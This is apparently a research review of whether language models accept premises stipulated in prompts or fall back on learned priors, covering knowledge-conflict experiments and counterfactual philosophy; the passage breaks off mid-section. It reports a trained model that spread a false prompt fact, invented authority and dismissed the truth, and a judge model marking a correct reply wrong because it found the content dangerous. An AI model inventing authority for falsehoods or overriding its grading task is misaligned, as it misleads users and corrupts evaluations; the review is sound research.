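# Do language models accept stipulated facts in scenarios or substitute their own priors?

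## What does it mean for a model to accept a stipulated fact?

Developers train a large language model on a very large body of text, from which it learns facts as well as grammar, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers often study how such a model reasons, or what it would do in some situation, by describing a scene in a prompt. They state some facts about the scene ("the medicine works for certain", "this company is real"), ask for a conclusion or a decision, and interpret the reply as a response to that scene. A stipulated fact, or premise, is a statement in a prompt that the model is meant to take as given, whether or not it is true. The researchers' interpretation is sound only if the model did take the premise as given.

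A model given a stipulated fact could instead answer from its prior, which is what it learned in training and would answer if the prompt contained nothing on the matter. Researchers also call the prior parametric knowledge. The context is everything in the prompt and conversation that the model can read while answering. Usually the context agrees with the prior or adds something the model never learned. When the context contradicts the prior, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. In the standard example, a user writes that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital of France.

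Developers train their models both to follow instructions and to be truthful, and these aims can conflict when a prompt stipulates something that contradicts what the model has learned. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's public rules for model behaviour, describes a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In an edition of the rules from before their October 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI listed a principle headed "Seek the truth together" right after the chain of command. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a corresponding text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and in the document's summary it stresses the high standards of honesty it wants Claude to hold.

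Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, suspect that the later stages of training make it harder for commercial models to adopt an untrue premise, because those stages reward consistency with memorised facts and discourage speculation. They did not test this on commercial models, but they trained small models from scratch to study the difficulty without that influence.

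Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, start from the observation that a model should sometimes accept what a user tells it and sometimes hold to what it knows. Neither habit is a defect, and which one is right depends a good deal on the user's purpose in making the statement.

### Stipulation, assertion and evidence

A user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" is stipulating a fact without claiming it is true, so replying that London is in England misses the point. Without "suppose", the sentence is an assertion, and a reader who knows better can fairly object. If the user instead pastes in a web page that lists London as the capital of France, the page is evidence, and a sensible reader asks how reliable it is.

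A reasoner who receives a claim X as a stipulation gives it a probability of 1 for the whole task. A reasoner who receives a document containing X as evidence moves from P(X) to P(X | D), the probability of X given D, where D is the existence of the document. This probability depends on how likely X was beforehand and how much likelier such a document is if X is true than if it is false. For example, if X started at one in a thousand and the document is twenty times likelier when X is true, X ends up at about 2 per cent.

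*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that a language model can reach the same prediction by observing outcomes or by being told a rate. Someone who has watched a coin land heads seven times in ten and someone told to assume a 70 per cent chance of heads will both predict heads. After a long run of tails, the observer should reconsider, but the person told to assume the rate should not if the instruction still stands.

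Ordinary wording blurs these distinctions. Du and colleagues sort the ways of expressing a belief into 19 types, and the same false claim about London can appear as a supposition, a flat statement, hearsay ("I've heard that...") or a citation of the *World Factbook*. A claim can also be presupposed, meaning that a sentence takes it for granted without asserting it. The question "When was the Eiffel Tower relocated to Berlin?" doesn't state that the tower moved, but nobody can answer it as asked without granting that it did.

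Models respond to some of these differences. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a sentence relevant to a hypothesis, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations (each a model and a way of calling it), the first wording moved the models' probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points further in the expected direction. This shows that the models are sensitive to a claim's source, but neither wording is a stipulation, so the experiment leaves open how models treat "suppose".

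Many experimental prompts phrase a stipulation as if it were an assertion. "The medicine works for certain" looks like a claim about a medicine, but the experimenter means it as a rule of the exercise, and the model has to work that out. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with editing, in which engineers alter a model's parameters to change a fact it has learned. They object that an update such as "The Space Needle is in London" arrives without a source, evidence or a surrounding conversation. A person told the same thing would use all of these to decide what to make of it.

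### Accepting without believing

People often reason from claims they do not believe. On the standard account, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), to accept a proposition is "to treat it as true for some reason". Believing it is the simplest reason, but there are others. A court presumes innocence for the sake of fairness, a planner assumes a flood to prepare for one, and a debater grants a point to see what follows from it. For a limited time and purpose, each ignores the possibility that the proposition is false.

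Conversation depends on this kind of acceptance. In an example from Stalnaker, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the glass holds Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink is beside the point, and he still learns that the man is a philosopher. Their common ground now includes the claim that the man is drinking a martini. Stalnaker defines common ground as what all parties accept for the purpose of the conversation, believe that all accept, believe that all believe that all accept, and so on. The claim could be common ground even if Alice also knew the glass held water.

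The participants must actually all recognize that they are taking the martini for granted. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants presuppose different things, and he notes that they may all fail to see the difference. The context is defective in this way when an experimenter thinks a premise is settled but the model has treated it as a doubtful claim.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, also separates acceptance from belief, but for him acceptance guides practical decisions and is not mere supposition or pretence. Stalnaker's broader notion suits experiments on models better, since experimenters usually ask a model only to suppose something. In this report, a model accepts a stipulated fact if it answers as that fact requires within the scenario, whether or not it treats the fact as true of the real world. Anthropic already allows for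 speech of this kind, which it calls "performative assertions". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, explains these as what a speaker says when playing devil's advocate or another character.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), following earlier work by Ward and colleagues, defines acceptance by behaviour, which avoids the hard question of whether a model has beliefs at all. An agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though it is certain that the proposition is true. The test is to change the input and see whether the behaviour changes. If the agent would do the same thing either way, its behaviour is not evidence of its attitude to the proposition. For example, a model that recommends surgery whether or not the prompt describes surgery as safe has not shown that it accepts that surgery is safe.

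The Ward definition, however, uses "acceptance" as a stand-in for belief, and for some purposes the two must be kept separate. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, aimed for belief. They trained models to treat a false statement in the prompt like a fact learned in training, and they counted a reply as a failure if it contained a phrase like "the provided facts say". That reply would still count as acceptance if the model went on to answer from the provided facts. Sutradhar and Roger also concede that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a fact or has learned to follow it. Acceptance is easier to check because it is a weaker requirement than belief.

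### Four responses to a premise

A model accepts a stipulated fact when it answers as though the fact were true. Suppose a prompt reads, "Assume that vitamin C cures every case of malaria and that the standard drug cures nine in ten. A clinic can afford to stock only one. Which should it choose?" A model that answers "vitamin C, because it never fails" has accepted the premise. It may add that vitamin C does not actually cure malaria, since this disclaimer does not change the basis for its answer.

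A model openly rejects a stipulated fact when it says that the premise is false, implausible or unreal, and then declines to answer or answers on other terms. Told that vitamin C cures malaria, for example, it might reply, "Vitamin C does not cure malaria, so the clinic should buy the standard drug." The experimenter can tell from this reply that the model did not accept the premise.

With silent substitution, the experimenter does not know that the model has set the assumption aside and answered from its prior, because the model never mentions it. The model replies "the standard drug", perhaps with a remark about supply or storage, and the reply looks like a judgement about the clinic described in the prompt.

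A model can also accept the premise too widely, by treating it as true of the real world. For example, if the user later asks in the same conversation what to pack for a trip to a malarial region, the model might suggest vitamin C. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately produced this type of behaviour. One model they trained carried a false fact from its prompt into a code-debugging task, invented authority to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated.

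A common measure captures only part of this variety. The context-following rate counts answers that agree with the context as a share of answers that agree with either the context or the prior:

CFR = C / (C + M)

Here C is the number of answers that match the context and M the number that match the model's memory. Du and colleagues ask two yes-or-no questions for each false fact (is Paris the capital? is London?) and score a case as C or M only when both answers support the same city. Asking both questions guards against models that favour one word. They discard replies other than yes or no, so the ratio leaves out cases where a model explains that London is not the capital. A bare "no" could come from open rejection or silent substitution, and a C could come from a model that has accepted the false fact too widely.

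### If Paris were in Italy

Accepting even a small premise takes several steps. Yamin and colleagues ask, "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" A model normally gets from the tower to a country by remembering that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France. The premise replaces the second fact, so to reach Italy the model must drop that fact, keep the first, and combine the first with the premise. Yamin and colleagues call dropping the second fact contextual override and keeping the first selective retrieval.

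The prompt doesn't state the tower's location, so a model must recall it to recognize that a premise about Paris is relevant to the question. By contrast, in "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?", the connection is obvious because the name is repeated.

A model can go wrong by ignoring the context and answering "France", or by relying on it too heavily and repeating whatever country the prompt mentions, which on this question gives the right answer by accident. Yamin and colleagues therefore also include questions with an irrelevant premise, such as which country the tower would be in if New York were Canadian. The answer is still "France", and a model that answers "Canada" is copying from the prompt. Answering "Italy" to the first question is good evidence of acceptance only if the model also answers "France" to the second.

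### How much else changes

An instruction to drop one fact and keep the rest leaves unclear what "the rest" includes. Philosophers met this difficulty in counterfactuals, sentences of the form "if A had been so, B would have been so". Someone certain that A is false can't evaluate them with ordinary conditional probability, because P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(A) is then zero. Building on a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, Stalnaker (1968) proposed in *A Theory of Conditionals* that a person instead add A hypothetically to their beliefs, adjust the others as far as consistency requires without giving up A, and see whether B then holds.

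He then restated the idea in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A selection function f takes the premise A and the actual world w and returns a world f(A, w) in which A is true and which otherwise differs from w as little as possible. "If A, then B" is true in w if and only if B is true in f(A, w). David Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) presents it, roughly requires B to be true in all the A-worlds most similar to ours, and there may be more than one. *Konditionale minimale Differenz* (Pafel, 2022) quotes Lewis's description of these as worlds without "gratuitous departure from actuality". For Paris, the nearest world seems to be one where a border runs differently and the city, including the tower, lies on the Italian side of it, because moving the tower as well would be a gratuitous change.

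Suppose a model is told that Paris is in Italy and asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. Most readers would take the expected answer to be "Italy", and they are surely right about what the questioner wants. But someone could accept the premise and still answer "France". The tower was built for a world's fair that France held in its own capital in 1889, and if Paris had always been an Italian city, the French might well have built the tower in Lyon. The one-word answer "France" therefore doesn't show whether a model ignored the premise or accepted it and drew an unexpected conclusion.

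Other premises have no preferred reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses examples from W. V. Quine. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? On Lewis's account, neither answer is true if the two kinds of world are equally close to the actual world. Whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had commanded in Korea depends on whether the speaker wants to bring him up to date or keep him as he was. Quine took such cases as grounds for scepticism about counterfactuals. Lewis drew the milder conclusion that context, including the speaker's purposes, helps to determine which worlds count, and Stalnaker had likewise left the choice of selection function to context.

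Hase and colleagues extend the problem to language models. An edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots doesn't indicate which nationality they share. Similarly, the premise that the moon is made of cheese leaves open whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The further a premise departs from the facts a model has learned, the harder it is to say what a correct answer would be.

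Adding detail to the premise of a counterfactual can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. Nelson Goodman observed that a match would have lit if struck, but would not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. An experimenter who adds a sentence to make a scenario more vivid may therefore change the right answer, and a model that then changes its answer may be reasoning well.

Stipulating that "the medicine works for certain" establishes that the patient will recover, but leaves open whether the drug has side effects, whether a regulator has approved it, and whether it will arrive in time. A model that hesitates to prescribe it may have doubted the premise, accepted the premise but filled in one of these details differently from the experimenter, or shared all the experimenter's assumptions but valued something other than recovery. Since choices depend on beliefs as well as values,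 an experimenter who assumes acceptance will attribute all three kinds of hesitation to the model's values.

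## When a prompt contradicts what a model remembers, which does it follow?

In the simplest test of acceptance, an experimenter sets up a knowledge conflict over a single fact, such as the capital of France, and asks the model for that fact. The test involves no decision, so the model's values hardly affect the answer. Researchers have run versions of this test since 2021, and their early results seemed to contradict each other.

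### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, worked with questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. They replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917, and when they asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and they reported a memorisation ratio:

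MR = M / (C + M)

C and M are the same counts as in the context-following rate, so MR is 1 − CFR. Longpre and colleagues also got many answers that matched neither the prompt nor the model's remembered answer, and both ratios leave these out. For example, one model was given text stating that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" and answered "the oiled bird".

A version of T5, an early Google model, trained on search-engine questions gave the remembered answer up to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the set of questions. A version trained on questions about news did so up to 75 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, later summarised the study as showing that models gave the remembered answer about 47 per cent of the time.

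Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result. They suspected that swapping names produced passages that no careful reader would trust. If London replaces Washington as the American capital in a sentence that also mentions the Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each false answer. A passage making Néma the capital of France, for example, cited the French government's website and described the royal palace there. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, each on questions for which it had shown a stable answer of its own.

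When Xie and colleagues only swapped names, the models tended to answer from memory, as the T5 models had. When they used the newly written passages, the same models followed the passages instead. With two such passages in the prompt, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer on 3.7 per cent of simple factual questions, and the other models did so on between 1.7 and 15.8 per cent. Jeripity Venkata estimates that models in this work followed the context about 96 per cent of the time. Because the models were the same with both kinds of passage, the way the passages were written must explain a good part of the difference.

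The T5 models had also recently been trained on some of the test questions. In one test, their memorisation ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions from their final round of training, but only 1.5 per cent on questions whose answers had not come up in that round. Much of their tendency to repeat memorised answers therefore came from that recent training, whereas a chatbot learns facts like the capital of France from general text.

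The receptiveness that Xie and colleagues found had limits. When they gave the models one passage supporting the remembered answer and one opposing it, ChatGPT kept that answer 43 per cent of the time and GPT-4 more than 60 per cent. GPT-4 kept it about half the time even when two passages opposed it and one supported it. Passage length also mattered, as ChatGPT chose the false answer in 56.7 per cent of cases when both passages were full length, but in 18.8 per cent when they cut the opposing passage to a bare statement.

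Changing one fact in an otherwise realistic scenario may create the same kind of imbalance. A single sentence states the false premise, while the rest of the description, like the Washington Monument, fits what the model remembers.

Training can remove most of a model's tendency to answer from memory when a passage contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to their training data and cut the memorization ratio from 29.5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a system trained to read many passages at once seldom answered from memory, with ratios below 3.6 per cent on search questions and 8.5 per cent on trivia.

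### A lone sentence, an earlier answer and an instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been comparing three different regimes. When a model is given a single contradicting source, the quality of the source should matter most. When the prompt contains both the source and the model's own answer, how well the model has learned the fact should matter most. When the task specifies which of the two to use, the instruction should dominate. On this account, the experiments with swapped names and those with fluent passages both belong to the first regime and differ only in the coherence of the passages, much as Xie and colleagues had argued. The regimes are more useful for explaining why models that accepted a contradicting passage on its own kept their original answer when another passage supported it.

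To test the account, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, most of them about creative works, from PopQA, a collection built from the database behind Wikipedia. Each question came with a false answer drawn at random from the same category and stated as fact in one sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The director was Gus Trikonis.) In one condition, the prompt contained only this sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered unaided, then received "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again. For 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to ignore it and use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

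| Model | False sentence alone | After answering in an earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When the instruction was to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer practically every time.

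These results are encouraging for scenario writers. Current models will nearly always repeat a false statement from the prompt when asked, provided nothing else in the prompt counts against it. The statement doesn't need a persuasive passage around it.

However, the models often did not know the correct answer in the first place. Without a document, Claude answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 40 per cent. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out the same weakness in the memorisation ratio, which is low both for a model that follows the context and for a model that never knew the answer. For the commercial models, knowing the answer made little difference. In a variant where a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98.2 per cent of the questions it had got right and 98.3 per cent of those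 it had got wrong. Knowledge made a large difference for Llama, which adopted the false answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions it had got right and 83.0 per cent of those it had got wrong.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop after an earlier answer to the structure of the conversation. A model that has given an answer in a previous turn sticks to it, while a reminder that begins "You said" has much less effect on the commercial models. But the wording changed along with the structure, and this may explain some of Claude's fall from 99.1 to 85.1 per cent. The phrase "New source disagrees" presents the false sentence as evidence from one side of a dispute, and it is reasonable to weigh evidence rather than simply accept it as one would a stipulation.

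The instruction to use one's own knowledge also came with a warning that the document might contain errors. Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study, which is clearly true for the three commercial models. An earlier answer had a stronger effect on DeepSeek, but part of that effect was hedging. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in that condition matched neither answer, and the table counts them as not following. The context-following rate excludes these replies and would be about 72 per cent (53.4 / 74.5).

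### How the task changes the effect

If an instruction can reverse a model's behaviour, then how often a model follows its context means little unless we know the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) held the facts constant and varied the task. To establish what each model believed, they asked each question in several wordings and kept only consistent answers. They then prepared passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For instance, a model might believe that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible alternative was Mars's gravity, and the absurd one was a dance party.

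In the easiest task, models copied out the sentence that answered the question, and contradictions barely lowered their scores. In another task, they had to answer from the passage alone, but in their own words or by making a small inference. Every model did worse on this task when the passage contradicted its prior knowledge, despite instructions to ignore that knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on ones that agreed with its prior knowledge.

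This looks inconsistent with the near-perfect obedience that Jeripity Venkata observed under a similar instruction. The most likely explanation is that repeating a name from a one-sentence document is close to copying, which Sun and colleagues' models also did without trouble. Their harder task involved a full passage, a written explanation and a choice among four options. When a model has to interpret a premise rather than repeat it, its memory has more opportunity to influence the answer. Xie and colleagues saw a hint of this in one small model, which kept its remembered answer 44.9 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions that took several steps of reasoning, compared with 1.7 per cent on simple questions.

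Sun and colleagues also gave models a passage and told them to answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 33.7 per cent when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8 per cent when the contradiction was absurd. Contradictions also caused problems in two other tasks, which required the model to report both answers and explain the disagreement.

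Adding reasons to a passage made models rely on it more, which helped when they were supposed to use the passage and hurt when they were supposed to use their own knowledge. Repeating the passage to reach the same length worked at least as well on the passage-only task and interfered less when models needed their own knowledge. An experimenter who wants a model to use a premise may therefore do better to repeat it than to argue for it.

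The same conflict can affect grading, because researchers often have a second model judge whether a reply matches the expected answer, and the judge can also follow what it remembers. In one case, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and the tested model repeated this. The expected answer was that one can treat a toothache at home, and the reply agreed with it, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, Sun and colleagues measured a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders, compared with 0.90 among the humans. An experimenter who relies on such a judge could record that a model rejected a premise it had accepted.

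### Absurd falsehoods

A model may also resist a false statement because it is impossible, even if the model doesn't remember the true answer particularly well. Longpre and colleagues tested this by replacing correct answers with ones of the wrong type, such as naming the United Nations instead of Saint Peter as the guardian of the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or a date with a name, the model gave the remembered answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions similar to its training questions.

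Jeripity Venkata discovered the same problem by accident. A program drew the false answers at random, so one prompt named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow as director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began decades after his death. A minority of the 60 standalone false sentences that Llama resisted were impossible in this way. A model could reject them by comparing dates, even if it had not learned who Paul's father was. According to the paper, other studies using PopQA may share the flaw.

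Absurdity does not always weaken a premise, however. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, absurdity helped models ignore a passage when they were supposed to answer from their own knowledge. When the task was to use the passage, the models showed no strong preference for the plausible version over the absurd one. A model may therefore follow an outlandish stipulation as readily as a modest one, provided the prompt makes clear that it should.

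Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, argues that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models resist context. Her group collected real documents for checking real claims and found that these seldom contradict a model's memory outright, and that models resisted them less often than they resisted artificial ones. This is a serious objection for designers of search tools, but it matters less for scenario experiments, whose premises are artificial by design.

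### Nineteen ways to mention London

All the experiments so far stated the false fact flatly or in a passage that read like a reference work. Du and colleagues compared 19 types of expression, grouped by grammatical form, source of the claim, speaker's certainty and tone. The tones range from academic prose to sarcasm and child-directed speech. They applied every type to about 3,450 false facts and tested 18 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. For each model, they dropped any case where it didn't already know the true fact, which avoids the ambiguity in the PopQA results.

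Du and colleagues ranked the 19 types by context-following rate within each model and tested whether each type's average rank differed from what shuffling would produce. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), emotional appeals ("Just accept the goddamn truth") and appeals to authority ranked significantly high, while weak claims ("might be") ranked significantly low. They also mention formal language as effective and reports of someone's belief as ineffective.

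Some of this behavior is sensible, since a person who hears that London might be the capital of France has no reason to say that it is. The advantage of authority is less reassuring, because the sources cited included "a random guy on the street" as well as Wikipedia and the White House. The phrase "according to" may cause part of the effect regardless of who is named after it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) looks for the internal representations behind the effect of stated authority.

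The wording of the question can matter even more than the wording of the claim. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts that gave a false capital for one of 218 countries, then asked for the capital in different ways. When the prompt ended in a plain question and the letter "A" for the answer, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 95 per cent of the time, presumably because "Of course" signals that the well-known answer should follow. A researcher who had tried only one of these endings would have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about the model. The prompts were raw text, without the usual chatbot formatting, so the difference might be smaller in ordinary conversation.

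### Inside or outside the supposition

Of the 19 types, suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France") and counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France") matter most for stipulated facts. Du and colleagues name neither as significantly more or less persuasive than the rest. But for these types the context-following rate doesn't measure acceptance, so this doesn't show that "suppose" works about as well as a flat assertion.

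After the sentence with "suppose", the test asks, "Is Paris the capital of France?" The prompt doesn't specify whether the question is about the supposed world or the real one. The right answer is "no" if it is about the supposed world and "yes" if it is about the real one. A model that fully accepted the supposition but took the question to be about the real world would therefore be counted as following its memory. A flat assertion doesn't create this ambiguity, because only one world is under discussion.

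Counterfactuals are a worse test of whether a model accepts what a prompt says. Someone can agree that London would be the capital of France if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany and still insist that Paris is the capital, because Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model that answers "London" has therefore misread the prompt, and one that answers "Paris" may have accepted it completely. However, the sample data that Du and colleagues print use the condition "Berlin were the capital of Germany", which is true, so a reader who accepts the conditional could infer that London is the capital.

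Adding "in this scenario" before the question would make clear that it is about the scenario. The results with "use only the document" suggest that models follow such explicit limits well, at least when they only have to repeat a name.

### Model size and later training

Longpre and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory. On questions similar to the training set, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15 per cent for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models of up to 32 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory (1 would mean that every larger model relied on memory more).

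Part of the effect is that larger models know more. The smallest models in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests could not name any book's author even without a false claim in the prompt, so they had no remembered answer to follow. Small models also copy from the prompt. When the prompt stated that the capital was *not* London, the smallest Pythia model (Pythia is a family of research models) favoured "London" over the true capital in about 97 per cent of cases, as often as it did without the "not". In the largest Pythia model, adding "not" reduced the figure from 51 to 9 per cent. A very small model that seems to accept a claim may only be repeating the last city it read.

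Du and colleagues tested only facts that each model knew and still found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed the context less, so missing knowledge is not the whole explanation. The decline was uneven, and across the types that differ in grammatical form, including suppositions and counterfactuals, the rate barely changed between the medium-sized and the largest models. The Qwen3 chat models of every size followed the context at a high rate.

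Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made most of the models that Du and colleagues compared less likely to follow the context. This fits with what Yamin and colleagues suspect, that later training makes it harder for models to adopt untrue premises. But Qwen3-8B followed the context 10.6 per cent more after tuning. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the effect differed between model families. On average, later training reduced reliance on memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral's Ministral-3. Another version of Ministral-3, trained to reason at length, relied on memory 5 points less than the untuned model. Evidently, how developers carry out later training matters more than whether a model has had any.

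These trends in small open models don't reliably predict how large commercial ones behave. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, the commercial models adopted a single false sentence more readily than Llama did, but were much better at disregarding it when asked. They seem to differ from the open models mainly in doing what the prompt calls for, whether that means using its claims or their own memory. Jeripity Venkata had tested them by May 2026, and they are the newest commercial models in any of the experiments described here.

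### Famous facts and changing facts

Some facts are harder to override than others. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a passage on each side, it kept its remembered answer about 80 per cent of the time for the most popular subjects, well above its average. Jeripity Venkata measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page and fitted an equation for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(v + 1)

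Here p is the probability that the model adopts the false answer after giving its own, and v is the number of page views. The estimates of b lie between −0.38 and −0.50, so each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views cuts the odds of adopting the false answer by 31 to 40 per cent. From the most obscure third of the questions to the best-known third, Claude's rate of adopting the false answer fell from 95.3 to 71.7 per cent and Llama's from 84.6 to 53.8 per cent. Gemini's rate hardly changed, and its link with popularity disappeared under a stricter analysis.

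When the false sentence stood alone, the fact's popularity made little difference to any model except Llama. Popularity therefore seems to make a model keep its own answer mainly when something else in the prompt, such as an earlier turn or a supporting passage, brings up that answer.

Popular facts are harder to override in some models but not in others. Fouilhé and colleagues used how often a country's name appears in ordinary text to estimate how often it appeared in the models' training data. In 17 of their 31 models, memory was clearly stronger for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no relation. The researchers suggest that models trained on so much text may have learned even rare facts securely, or that the word counts may not match those models' training data.

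In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared facts with a single lasting answer, facts that change over time and facts that depend on one's point of view. Models were less certain of the changing and disputed facts, yet harder to sway on them with new context. It is surprising that a model would give up its memory of a birthplace more easily than its memory of a head of government, since it must have read several names for the head of government. According to Augenstein, who took part in the study, a fact's changeability was the most consistent sign that a model would resist new context, and a better one than the fact's popularity.

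Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect in the PopQA questions by counting how often editors had revised each subject's database entry. The number of revisions did not predict resistance after controlling for popularity. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because a finished work's director or author doesn't change, and frequent revisions to a film's entry mostly reflect its editors' enthusiasm. The count also covered the whole entry, not the particular fact. If the earlier finding holds more widely, a scenario that stipulates a new prime minister or a new price will meet more resistance than one that changes someone's birthplace, even though a new prime minister is far easier to believe.

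## Can models reason from a premise they know to be false?

A model can repeat a false claim about a country's capital without reasoning about it. In most scenarios, the model also has to work out what follows from the premises.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although whales don't walk, and a person who judges it correctly has to set aside what they know about whales. Such arguments are a cleaner test of whether a model accepts a stipulated fact than the question about Paris and the Eiffel Tower, because a valid conclusion follows whatever else is true in the imagined world. Nobody has to decide which imagined world is most like ours.

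### Belief bias in people and early models

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, measured it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They used valid and invalid syllogisms, each with either a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. The table gives the percentage of each of these four kinds that people accepted. The table's examples come from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*.

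| Argument | Example | Accepted by people in 1983 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers | 89 |
| Valid, unbelievable | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk | 56 |
| Invalid, believable | All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers | 71 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects | 10 |

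People accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. Logic still affected their judgments, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable.

*Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in the language models of the time, which reasoned more accurately when the logical answer agreed with common knowledge. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. Models had to add numbers in base 9, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and run programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero. GPT-4 did much worse than under the normal rules, though usually better than chance.

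Both results are now dated, but Wu and colleagues' use of simple questions to check that the model understood each new rule is still useful. The model usually did understand, so its mistakes came largely from lack of practice with the rule, just as a person who fully accepts that they must add in base 9 will still make mistakes.

### Cats that are not felines

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, introduced a set of 1,800 logic problems called CounterLogic. They started from ten chains of categories, such as siameses, which are cats, which are felines. From each chain they wrote true sentences ("All cats are felines") and false ones ("Some cats are not felines"), and they put these sentences into nine standard forms of argument. The simplest form is modus ponens:

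if p then q; p; therefore q

In the invalid versions, an unrelated sentence replaces the conclusion. Each form has equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, and equal numbers that agree and conflict with common knowledge, so a model can't succeed by checking whether the conclusion is true. GPT-4o then rewrote the arguments in everyday language.

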